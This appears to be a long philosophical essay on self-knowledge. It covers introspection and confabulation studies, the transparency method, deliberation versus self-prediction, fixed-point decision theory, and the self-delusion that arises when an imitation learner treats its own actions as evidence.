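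Five newer studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), measured access more directly. Participants chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the descriptions. They report that participants described their own processes more accurately than informed observers did. This is evidence of privileged access, but it fits Carruthers's account as well as the Monitoring Mechanism, since on both accounts a person has private data. It is also compatible with the stocking study, because someone who compares rents is likely to be thinking about rent, whereas few shoppers think about which end of the table they are at.

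People can also explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most failed to notice the switch, and many gave reasons. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might say he had chosen the blonde woman because he preferred blondes.

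Studies of split-brain patients show the same thing more starkly. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right. When he pointed to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

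Supporters of a monitoring mechanism can answer that the surgery had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the snow scene, and that the patient was again explaining a cause. But he gave no sign of knowing that he was guessing. Carruthers emphasizes cases like this because they show that an explanation can feel direct when it is an interpretation. Few such patients exist, but one is enough to show this. A person's impression that she observes her thoughts directly is therefore poor evidence that she does.

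### An experiment on current beliefs

None of these mistakes is clearly about what a person believes as she speaks. For evidence of such a mistake, Carruthers relies on experiments in which students write essays against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Some students feel free to refuse, and others feel they have little choice. He reports that only those who felt free express a more favourable view of higher fees afterwards, although the two groups write equally good arguments.

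Carruthers thinks the students who felt free are uncomfortable because they see themselves as having chosen to do something bad. When the questionnaire arrives, they try out possible answers and select one that makes their action seem less bad. If they could directly detect that they still opposed the fees, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse. He doubts that they change their minds, because their discomfort lasts until they can express a view and then goes away.

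This would be a mistake in detecting a belief, which Nichols and Stich could not explain as bad reasoning about causes. But the pattern has not held up well. In a replication that David Vaidis and colleagues published in 2024, with 39 laboratories and almost 4,900 participants, those who felt free to refuse ended up with about the same attitudes as those who did not. Both groups moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject. Students who wrote a case for higher fees may have found it somewhat persuasive, in which case their answers were accurate.

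Peters argues that even if every experiment on mistaken self-explanation had held up, the results would show only that people often lack direct access to their attitudes. Carruthers needs the further claim that they never have it. He supports this claim partly by appealing to simplicity, since one faculty is simpler than two, and partly by challenging Nichols and Stich. They allow that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes detect their beliefs directly, so they must explain when each happens. They answer by distinguishing detecting from reasoning, but they apply the distinction inconsistently. They hold that people answer the question "how did you solve that problem?" by detecting their thoughts, yet that a child who has to say how she knows what is in a drawer is reasoning.

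### Children, autism and schizophrenia

If people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, a child should become able to attribute beliefs to herself and to others at about the same age, and damage to the faculty should affect both abilities. Researchers have looked for cases where these predictions fail.

Some of the evidence for a separate mechanism comes from three-year-olds. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues let children look into a box or kept them from looking, then asked whether they knew what was inside. The children did well when the question was about themselves and significantly worse when it was about another child who had or had not looked. Nichols and Stich cite this study and another, in which 75% of three-year-olds could say whether a drawing of a turtle had looked to them as if it was on its back or on its feet before they changed seats, but only 33%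 to 50% could say how it looked to someone sitting opposite. These results favour a separate mechanism, but a child may be able to answer "do you know what is in the box?" by noticing whether an answer comes to mind, without having any idea what knowledge is.

False beliefs give the opposite result. In the usual test, a child sees a candy box, learns that it contains pencils, and has to say what another child will think is inside. Three-year-olds tend to answer "pencils", and also tend to say that they thought it held pencils before they saw inside. Peters cites a review of 178 studies of false belief, which found that children improved at the same ages whether the belief was their own or someone else's.

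Nichols and Stich reply that the child has to remember a past belief, and that her undeveloped theory of mind may override a weak memory. Tim German and Alan Leslie tested this by videotaping children as they searched for a biscuit in the wrong place. Children who watched the tape of themselves were much more likely to attribute a false belief than children who watched someone else make the same mistake. This is good support for the reply, but it is one experiment against a large and consistent body of results.

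Nichols adds that toddlers assume others want what they themselves want. At 14 months, children gave an experimenter the crackers they liked themselves, even after she showed disgust at crackers and pleasure at broccoli. By 18 months they took her reaction into account. Nichols infers that the younger children knew their own desires before they could detect the experimenter's. But a child can hand over the food she likes without thinking about anyone's desires, including her own.

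One argument for a dedicated mechanism is that autistic people often have trouble understanding other people's minds but can still report what is in their own. Nichols and Stich rely on a study in which three adults diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome carried a beeper and wrote down whatever was in their minds when it sounded. Two of them could do this, and one of those two reported picturing a new key turning in the lock to figure out why it did not work. The third reported no inner experience at the beeps, although he could discuss his current experience in interviews.

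This is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. All three adults could pass simple tests of reading other minds, so their theory of mind was at least partly working, and the one who could not do the beeper task also did worst on those tests. Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, similarly object that the participants were few and high-functioning, and they mention other results that suggest serious problems with introspection in autism. In a larger study that Nichols describes, autistic children explained how they had memorised a list about as well as other children did, and the quality of their explanations was unrelated to whether they passed false-belief tests.

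The argument would be complete if some patients with schizophrenia had the reverse pattern, with good knowledge of other minds and poor access to their own. Nichols and Stich point to patients who feel that an outside force controls their actions or removes their thoughts. One described himself as a puppet on cosmic strings, watching his own fingers pick up a pen. The psychologist Christopher Frith had attributed such experiences to a failure to monitor one's own intentions, and he later attributed that failure to a faulty theory of mind. But he and a colleague then found that patients with these symptoms answered questions about other people's minds quite well. Nichols and Stich conclude that the Monitoring Mechanism has failed in these patients.

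According to Bello and Guarini, larger studies have since found that people with different categories of schizophrenia have trouble reading other minds. This makes the claimed double dissociation, in which each ability fails while the other survives, much less secure than it looked. The puppet patient is also an odd example of failing to detect a belief. He has lost the sense that he is moving his own fingers, which a simpler mechanism can explain.

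### Marking one's own actions

When an animal moves its eyes, the image of the world shifts across them, and the animal has to distinguish this from movement in the world. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of the commands it sends to the muscles, which they called an efference copy. In their account, the brain uses this copy to predict what the senses should register as a result of the movement, then subtracts the prediction from what they do register, leaving only the input that comes from outside.

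They supported the idea with experiments on flies. If a striped drum turns around a fly, the fly turns with it. If the fly turns by itself inside a stationary drum, the stripes also slide across its eyes, but it does not turn back to follow them. To test whether this is because the fly switches off its response to stripes whenever it moves, the researchers twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that its eyes registered movement in the wrong direction. The fly would have walked normally if it had switched off its response, but it went round in circles.

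The fly circles because it subtracts the movement it expects to see from the movement it sees. Suppose it turns right at 10 degrees per second. Normally the stripes slide left at 10 degrees per second, as the fly expects, so nothing remains after the subtraction. With the head upside down, the eyes register 10 degrees per second to the right. Subtracting the expected leftward movement gives 20 degrees per second to the right, so the fly turns further right to follow the stripes, which keeps the error going.

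The same mechanism may explain why people cannot easily tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Frith and Daniel Wolpert had people move a robotic arm with one hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked foam across the other palm. The touch felt more tickly as the researchers increased the delay between the robots from zero to 200 milliseconds, and also when the foam moved in a different direction from the hand.

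Participants caused the touch in every condition, so if the brain simply labelled the touch as self-caused, the tickle should have been reduced every time. The effect of the delay suggests that the brain instead predicts what each action will feel like and compares the prediction with the sensation. A predictive learner treats any event this way, except that here its input includes the motor command. An efference copy therefore needs a special channel from the motor system to the predictor, but it does not clearly need a special rule.

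In another study, Blakemore and colleagues found that patients with hallucinations or experiences of outside control rated their own touch about as intense as someone else's. Healthy people and other patients rated their own touch as weaker. This finding fits the puppet patient better than a broken Monitoring Mechanism does. If his brain fails to predict his fingers' movement, it will seem to come from elsewhere, even if his access to his beliefs is intact.

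Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, argues that an agent must mark its own actions to learn what causes what, because it has to distinguish events it brings about (intervention) from events it only sees (observation). He calls the representation that separates them a first-order self. An agent that only predicts itself may still fail to make this distinction.

Bennett describes each episode in the agent's life as a set of statements that are true of it. A candidate for the first-order self is a set of statements $c$ such that

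$$c \subseteq I \text{ for every intervention } I, \qquad c \not\subseteq O \text{ for every observation } O.$$

The statements in $c$ are all true whenever the agent acts, and never all true when it only watches. Suppose that each time the warehouse robot turns itself, its motor current rises and its camera view swings round. When someone pushes it, the view swings but the current does not rise. "The view swings" is not a candidate, because it is also true when the robot is pushed. Both "the current rises" and "the current rises and the view swings" are candidates. Bennett selects the weakest candidate, the one compatible with the largest number of fuller descriptions, and breaks ties in favour of fewer statements. Here that is "the current rises". He proves that the selected candidate never contains a smaller one, because removing statements never reduces the number of compatible fuller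 descriptions.

A second theorem is meant to show that agents need such a tag. If an agent's next action depends only on its internal state, and that state is the same after opening a door as after seeing the door open, it will act the same way in both cases. So if it would do better by acting differently, its state must differ between the two episodes, even when its description of them is identical. Bennett calls that difference a tag.

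This argument is valid, but any difference in the agent's state meets its requirement, whether a designer built it in or the agent learned it. The two theorems cover different situations. If a candidate $c$ exists, no intervention can have the same description as an observation, because the description would have to both include $c$ and omit it. The robot that can read its motor current already has what it needs in its data, and an ordinary learner could find it. The second theorem matters only when the descriptions omit everything that would reveal who acted. The agent then needs a special channel, and it needs a special rule only if it also treats its own actions differently as evidence.

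Bennett's simulation compared two rules an agent could use to choose among candidates, one picking the weakest and the other the shortest. In its randomly generated toy worlds, a misleading feature separated interventions from observations in training as well as the real one did. The rules disagreed on about 31% of tasks. When all future constraints were equally likely, picking the shortest reduced the odds of generalising correctly by an average of 13 bits, or a factor of about 8,000. Picking the weakest did not reduce them, as Bennett's theory guarantees under that assumption. When some constraints were likelier than others, the average reduction was about 7.3 bits for the shortest and 0.2 bits for the weakest.

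In both the definition and the simulation, the episodes are already sorted into interventions and observations. A real agent needs some way to tell them apart. The warehouse robot's motor controller could add a single bit to each log entry to record whether it had just sent a command.

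## The view that some self-knowledge is not observation

According to the third position, an agent often knows what it believes or will do because it decides the matter itself. A robot that marks its commands in its log can look up whether it has just decided to turn left, but people rarely find out about their decisions this way. Someone who decides to leave a party knows she is about to go without consulting a record or watching her feet.

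### Answering a question about belief by looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known example in 1982, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. To answer whether I think there will be a third world war, I have to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as I would to answer whether there will be one. *Doxastic Agent's Awareness* applies this to the weather. To find out whether I believe that it will rain, I look outside or check the forecast. If I conclude that it will rain, I can say that I believe it will. Philosophers call this the transparency method because I look through the question about my belief to a question about the world.

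The method is puzzling, because dark clouds are not evidence about my mind. Many things are true that I don't believe, so "I believe that it will rain" does not follow from "it will rain". The philosopher Alex Byrne (a different person from Steven Byrnes) admits this in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), but he still thinks that the step gives us knowledge. In 2005 he had put it as a rule:

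> If p, believe that you believe that p.

To apply the rule, a person has to use p as a premise, and she can't do that without believing p. So when she concludes that she believes p, she is right.

The conclusion is true even if the premise is false. Suppose a woman believes that she will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told her so. She has no good reason to believe it, and it won't happen. If she applies the rule, she correctly concludes that she believes she will meet one. Strictly, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* explains, she has only tried to follow the rule, since following it requires recognising that p is true. But trying is enough to make her conclusion true. By contrast, the rule "if p, believe that you know that p" would give her a false conclusion, because a false belief isn't knowledge.

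Byrne's rule works only for one's own beliefs. If I infer from the clouds that my neighbour believes it will rain, I may well be wrong, since he may not have looked outside. Byrne can therefore explain why people have a way of finding out about their own beliefs that nobody else can use, and why it is so reliable. He calls his theory "economical" because it needs only abilities that people already use on other subjects. A person has to be able to find out whether it will rain and to draw a conclusion, but she doesn't need a special mechanism for detecting her beliefs.

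*Doxastic Agent's Awareness* objects that reliability is not enough. A person who moved from "it will rain" to "penguins exist" would never reach a false conclusion either, but the step would make no sense to her. The step from "it will rain" to "I believe that it will rain" does make sense to her, and the rule's reliability doesn't explain why. Barnett's *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* also objects to treating this step as a justified inference. Byrne defends the method by saying that he is describing how people already find out what they believe, and that we should assume it gives knowledge unless someone shows that it can't. This is a fair reply to a sceptic, but it doesn't explain why the step to "I believe that it will rain" makes sense to the person when the step to "penguins exist" doesn't.

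Other critics say that looking outward creates beliefs when it should reveal them. If I had never thought about a third world war, Evans's question would prompt me to form an opinion, and I would learn nothing about what I believed before. Byrne replies that his rule is for finding out what one believes now and doesn't require a fresh investigation. Someone who remembers that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii can apply the rule to what she remembers. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* nevertheless argues that the method fails to explain privileged access to beliefs.

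### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran does not see it as an objection that looking outward can create a belief. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) describes his view as distinguishing two paths to self-knowledge. If someone asks whether I believed yesterday that it would rain today, I look for evidence about myself, perhaps in my memory. If they ask whether I believe that it is raining now, I consider whether it is raining. On this second path, I know what I believe because I have just decided what to believe.

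Moran thinks I may answer whether I believe it will rain by considering the weather, because I assume my reasons determine what I believe. Nobody could deliberate without this assumption. Weighing the evidence for rain would be pointless if my belief might stay the same whatever I concluded.

Byrne thinks Moran mistakes a special case for the general one. The woman who remembers where Obama was born made up her mind long ago, but she knows what she believes in the same way as someone who has just decided. And no one can deliberate about whether her elbow hurts. Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that anyone who can assert things for reasons must be able to know her beliefs in Moran's way, which makes this kind of self-knowledge fundamental. Byrne answers that such a person can also know her settled beliefs by his rule, so the ability to assert things doesn't show that self-knowledge through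 deliberation is fundamental.

Moran's assumption is sometimes false. In an example from *Doxastic Agent's Awareness*, Sally concludes that a friend likes her but keeps withholding secrets and asking for reassurance. The paper counts her as believing that the friend dislikes her. If that is right, Sally can consider the evidence about her friend, sincerely say "I believe that she likes me", and be wrong. The case is also a problem for Byrne, whose rule is safe only if nobody can reason from a premise without believing it.

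### Self-blindness

Sydney Shoemaker objected to inner sense by imagining a person he calls self-blind. She is rational and has the concept of belief, but she can find out what she believes only in the ways she finds out what other people believe. Shoemaker argued that such a person is impossible, whereas she should be possible if people perceived their beliefs, just as a rational person can be blind.

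Suppose a self-blind woman believes it is raining. She can see that it would be absurd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. She will therefore see that whenever she would say it is raining, she should also say yes if asked whether she believes it. She can also work out that telling people what she believes will help them cooperate with her. She ends up talking and acting like someone who knows her own beliefs, and Shoemaker concluded that she does know them.

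Byrne uses the same idea in an empirical argument. We know of nobody who has lost the ordinary way of knowing her own mind while her reasoning stayed intact, and he thinks the obvious explanation is that self-knowledge requires only reasoning and other general abilities. The schizophrenia cases that Nichols and Stich cite might have been counterexamples, but later studies cast doubt on them. However, if Shoemaker is right that a self-blind person would behave like everyone else, nobody would notice one, so our failure to find any is weak evidence for Byrne's explanation.

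Declan Smithies uses the same absurd sentence to argue for the stronger conclusion that rational thinkers know all of their beliefs. He thinks this best explains why it is always irrational to believe "p, but I don't believe that p". Gertler (2021) questions this conclusion in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*. The conclusion sets a very high standard for rationality, since most people have many beliefs they have never thought about.

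### Deciding and predicting

A person may also know what she will do because she has decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes this from prediction with the story of a student who volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts she will go for a walk, but she hasn't decided to. If she had decided to, her view about what she will do would rest instead on her reasons for walking.

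Byrne uses this difference to extend his method to intentions. Someone who concludes "I will go to the dinner party" can infer that she intends to go, unless she thinks her belief rests on evidence. A runner knows from evidence that a marathon will wear down her shoes, so she doesn't conclude that she intends to wear them down.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a person can't predict what she will do while she is deciding what to do. As Isaac Levi put it, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of this claim. On the weak version, the person deciding can't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she can't give them any probability at all.

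Spohn and Levi both rely on the idea that probabilities show up in betting. If I think an event is 45% likely, then 90 dollars is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it happens. Spohn's point is that bets on one's own actions don't work like this. Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to go to the theatre, and that staying at home is worth 4 dollars more to her. Consider two bets that she will go:

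| Price of bet | Payout if she goes | Price ÷ payout | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 |

The two bets have the same odds, so a person who assigned a fixed probability to going to the theatre should find them equally fair. But the first bet makes going the better choice, so she can take the bet and go. The second doesn't gain her enough to make going worthwhile. Only the net gain matters to her, so she has no betting rate for going to the theatre and, on Spohn's view, no probability for it.

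Rabinowicz replies that the first bet is attractive only if she is sure she will go once she takes it. If she is sure because she knows she is rational, she can give an option a probability of 1, which contradicts even the weak version. He tries a second form of the argument, which needs only the assumption that a bet would make her more likely to go. But that argument would also apply to a bet on whether she will go next month, and it would be strange if nobody could predict what she will do next month.

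Levi argues differently, treating an action and a bet on it as one choice. If going to the theatre is an agent's better option, she should be as willing to go and bet that she will go as to go without betting, even if winning returns only what she paid for the bet. Levi infers that if she has a probability for going, it must be 1. Her probability of staying at home is then 0, and Levi thinks an act isn't open to someone who is certain she won't do it. Only the right act would be available, so rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concludes that she has no probabilities for her options.

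Rabinowicz compares the woman to a motorist behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he doesn't want to accelerate. Similarly, she may be willing to take the bet as part of a plan to go to the theatre, but not on its own. This is a good answer to Levi's inference about her betting rate. Levi defended his position in a reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

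Alan Hájek also rejects the strong version in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and proposes several uses for assigning probabilities to one's own options. Vavova calls his attack on the arguments masterful, but questions his conclusion that deliberation and prediction don't conflict.

James Joyce, a philosopher who works on decision theory, thinks people need to assign probabilities to their own choices in order to decide. As a woman considering a trip to the theatre comes to see going as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide to go, and once she is certain, she has decided. Her belief makes itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking, and she may therefore ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably go, so I should go" is bad reasoning, but he thinks she can avoid it by leaving the probability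 out when she works out how good each option is.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They trace Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who measured people's probabilities by their choices between bets. In Ramsey's model each choice is like a switch that the agent sets, so there is nothing for her to be uncertain about. Joyce uses "belief" for part of what Ramsey would call an intention. A digital assistant could estimate from its owner's past orders that he will probably choose pizza, and Joyce and Levi could both accept that estimate. They also agree that the owner doesn't need to base his choice on it. I think this point matters more than whether we call his growing intention a probability.

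### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

If a belief about a decision can make itself true, an agent might not need a separate step in which it picks an action. Abram Demski explores this possibility in *FixDT*, an essay about what Scott Garrabrant named "fixed-point decision theory". One of its examples is the railway platform in *Harry Potter* that people can reach only if they believe that they can walk through a wall. If an agent began with a fixed probability of getting through, it would already be stuck with the result. Demski's agent begins instead with a function $f$ that describes how the world responds to its probabilities. It then chooses a probability $p$ that meets two conditions:

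1. The probability must be consistent with its own effects, so that $p = f(p)$. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.
2. If there are several fixed points, the agent must choose the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by its own values.

For the wall, both 0 and 1 are fixed points, because the agent gets through if it is sure that it can and fails if it is sure that it can't. An agent that wants to catch the train should choose 1. Tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so for rain, $f$ has the same value whatever $p$ is, and there is only one fixed point. Demski requires $f$ to be continuous, which ensures that at least one fixed point exists.

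An engineer could make a robot act by connecting its motor directly to its belief about the motor, as with the predictor and actuator in *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*. But the robot would have to learn which events respond to its beliefs, and Demski thinks this is a problem for the theory.

Suppose the motor runs whenever the robot's probability that it will run is above 50%, and otherwise stays off. Both 0% and 100% are then self-fulfilling. The robot gives this correct account a weight of 20%. It gives the other 80% to a mistaken account, on which the chance that the motor runs is always half the robot's probability. If the robot considers a probability of 100%, its combined expectation is

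$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 60\%.$$

So 100% is not consistent with what the robot expects. If it tries 60%, the same calculation gives 44%, and if it tries 44%, the result is below 18%. The only consistent value is 0%, so the robot settles on that and the motor stays off.

Both accounts predicted this, so under Bayes' rule their weights don't change. The robot could watch the motor stay off for years without learning that it could have turned the motor on. It can't compare the fixed points by experiment in the usual way, because it never observes $f$, only what happens at the belief it has chosen. At a fixed point, the results agree with that belief.

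Demski doesn't claim to have proved that learning is impossible, and he thinks an agent may be able to learn fixed points that are "attractive", meaning that when its belief is close to the fixed point, the result is even closer. If a motor runs 97% of the time when the robot is 90% confident that it will, experience favours hypotheses that raise the robot's confidence. But an attractive fixed point can be a bad one. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs cause about 5% more runs than it forecast. Honest reporters would keep raising their forecasts, and bank runs would keep increasing. The network could cut its forecasts by 10%, but they would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers might learn to add the 10% back.

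An engineer could also build a motor that favours better outcomes, so that only good actions are fixed points. But the more the motor does this, the more it makes the decisions itself.

### Goals in a web of beliefs

Richard Ngo builds on Demski's idea in a sketch of agents as "belief webs", in which each belief tends to be consistent with nearby beliefs but not necessarily with all the others. Like Demski, he treats actions as self-fulfilling beliefs, but he also tries to explain goals as a kind of pressure on beliefs.

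His example is someone who wants to win a race next month. She thinks she has a 36% chance of winning if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. If $t$ is her probability of training, her probability of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = 0.36t + 0.04(1-t).$$

She starts with a 25% probability of training, so her probability of winning is $0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12$. Now suppose that her goal takes the form of an artificially high belief, a 28% probability of winning. If the 36% and 4% stay as they are, she can make her beliefs consistent again only by raising her probability of training to 75%:

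$$0.36 \times 0.75 + 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.28.$$

Because her belief about training is self-fulfilling, she really does become more likely to train, and so more likely to win.

She can't determine from evidence whether 25% or 75% is the right probability of training. Suppose one runner is 25% confident each month that she will train and trains in 25 months out of 100, while another is 75% confident and trains in 75. Each runner's record supports her own confidence. The second runner has a better chance of winning, which is a reason to want her belief but not evidence for it. Race results, however, can show that the 36% and 4% are wrong.

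Ngo sees two problems with treating a goal as a fixed belief. First, a runner who only wants to win should be certain to train, which would give her a 36% chance of winning, but she settles on a 75% chance of training only because he fixed her belief that she will win at 28%. Second, if he had fixed it at 50%, no amount of training would have made her beliefs consistent, and she would have had to persuade herself that training works better than it does.

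He therefore replaces the fixed belief with a "drive", a force that pulls her probability of winning up. Evidence acts as an "anchor" that holds the 36% and 4% nearly in place. No evidence anchors her probability of training, so it can rise almost to 100%. In a perfectly rational agent, the drives would be so weak relative to the evidence that they moved only beliefs it leaves open.

Ngo says he still has to make this precise. A belief web might settle into a poor equilibrium. For example, the runner might expect not to train and therefore not train. Demski's agent avoids this by comparing all the fixed points. Ngo wants to avoid that search, partly because it leads to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's reasoning about its own choice can make it take five dollars instead of ten. He suggests that a web could explore a hypothetical without interference from its current beliefs, but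 he doesn't know how to build one that does.

Ngo is also unsure about self-reference. The runner needs a belief like "if I believe that I will train, I will train", and may need further beliefs about that one. He hopes that logical inductors can handle such beliefs without paradox, but he has not worked out whether these further beliefs cause problems.

### Where observation and machinery are still needed

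Even if these philosophers are right, people must learn many things about themselves from evidence. A decision settles only what is up to the agent now. Ramsey noted that a person can treat her own future conduct as something to predict, and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by regarding her future self almost as someone else. Someone who takes up running and quits every February has good evidence about whether she will quit next February. Sally could learn from her own behaviour that she doesn't trust her friend. A robot with a bad wheel that decides to turn left still needs its camera to find out whether it turned.

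The third position also comes close to the second, that self-observation needs a dedicated mechanism. Byrne's rule is special because people can apply it only to themselves, though it doesn't require a special faculty. The rule also has the same input and output as Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism, and in a computer program the two might be hard to tell apart. Peters asked how such a mechanism could distinguish a belief from a supposition, and Byrne faces a similar question. A person who supposes for the sake of argument that it will rain can also reason from that premise, and something has to stop her from concluding that she believes it will rain.

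Looking outward only partly explains how the robot can report "I am 70% confident that the shelf is empty". The shelf is either empty or not, so the robot can't get the 70% figure just by looking at it. Even if the robot calculates the figure by weighing its evidence, a designer still has to connect that calculation to the part of the robot that makes the report.

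## What happens when an agent treats its own actions as evidence

The warehouse robot treats robot 8's turns as evidence of obstacles. It could draw the same inference from its own turns, but it would learn nothing new, because it already has the camera image that made it turn. The inference does harm when the robot has learned to act by copying someone who knew more than it does.

### An imitator that convinces itself

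Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A program watches her play many rounds and learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box she opens. Then the program has to play by itself, without seeing inside the boxes. As far as it can tell, she would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice the way it treated hers, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, and it would have been just as certain had it picked the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

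The expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in the left aisle or the right aisle. A worker who knows where it is goes left with a probability of 0.9 if it is on the left, and 0.1 if it is on the right. The warehouse robot has learned this by watching her. When it has to fetch a parcel without knowing where it is, it predicts that she would go left with a probability of

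$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The robot therefore picks a direction at random and happens to go left. If it conditions on that, its probability that the parcel is on the left becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5} = 0.9.$$

The robot has learned nothing about the parcel, because it chose at random. The mistake also reinforces itself. If the robot has to choose again before it can see down the aisle, it will expect the worker to go left with a probability of 82%. A second "left" would raise its confidence to about 99%.

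Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the action as an intervention, meaning that the agent has set its value and so the value is no evidence about its usual causes. They write this as $do(a)$. For a hypothesis $\theta$, an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

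The first is conditioning and the second is intervention, which differs only in leaving out the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. Under intervention, the robot's probability stays at 0.5 until it looks down the aisle and learns from what it sees in the usual way.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The program imitates an expert who picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They report three runs of twenty rounds with each rule. When the program conditioned on its own choices, it found the best machine in one run and spent most of the other two on a bad one. In one of those two, it chose the same bad machine 19 times, although it won only five rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions,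 it had largely settled on the best machine by the end of each run.

Three runs only illustrate the result, but the probabilities explain it. Each time the program chooses machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular other machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the program divides those odds by 3. So even a losing round doubles the odds, and the program can keep losing on machine 3 while becoming more confident that it is the best.

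### What an agent needs in order to intervene

To leave out the factor for its own actions, an agent has to know which events are its own actions. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the efference copy in animals. For a language model, they argue, the words it generates are actions and the words the user types are observations, though both appear in the same text. They imagine a fast food assistant that wrongly tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. He corrects it twice, but it repeats the answer each time he asks again. On their account, the assistant has treated its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

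One recommendation is to treat a symbol and its self-generated version as two different symbols, but this makes learning harder because there are more possible sequences. If each symbol is 0 or 1, there are 8 possible sequences of three. If each symbol could also come from either the agent or the outside world, there are 64.

Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method, "counterfactual teaching", that should lead a system to treat its own actions as interventions. The learner first predicts what an expert would do, and then acts. The expert then reveals what she would have done, and the learner's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to her action. The expert has to be available throughout training, because once the learner does something different from a recording, the recording can't show what she would have done next in the learner's situation. Ortega and colleagues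 describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

The agent also needs to know what causes what. If opening a box put the prize in it, the program would be right to conclude from its own choice that the prize was there. The expert's record is the same whether or not opening a box puts the prize in it, since her choices always match the prize.

Intervention is therefore a special rule that depends on both a label and causal knowledge. It makes no difference when the robot can see the parcel before it chooses, because the robot then learns nothing more from its choice under either rule. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem is limited in many practical settings because the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts.

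### Conditioning with a correct self-model

Someone who thinks ordinary learning is enough can reply that the robot's mistake was in its hypotheses. It treated its turn as if an informed worker had made it, when the turn really came from a program that didn't know where the parcel was. Suppose it had modelled this program correctly, as one that goes left half the time wherever the parcel is. Conditioning on "left" would then have given

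$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5,$$

which is the same answer as intervention.

This works for any agent whose beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. Suppose each hypothesis pairs a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, and its weight is the product $\omega(\pi)\,w(\nu)$. After a history $h$, the agent takes action $a$ and conditions on it. The new weight of an environment is

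$$w(\nu \mid h, a) = \frac{w(\nu \mid h) \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu' \mid h) \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)} = w(\nu \mid h).$$

The sum over policies is the probability of the action, and it is the same for every environment, so it cancels. The action changes the agent's beliefs about its policy but not about its environment. Each percept changes only the weights of environments, so the two sets of beliefs remain independent.

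Wyeth and Hutter show the same thing for a universal agent, one that considers every policy and environment in a very broad class and gives the simpler ones more weight. The probability it assigns to a whole history factorises:

$$\sum_{\pi,\nu} \omega_\pi w_\nu\,\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \Big(\sum_\pi \omega_\pi\,\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})\Big)\Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})\Big).$$

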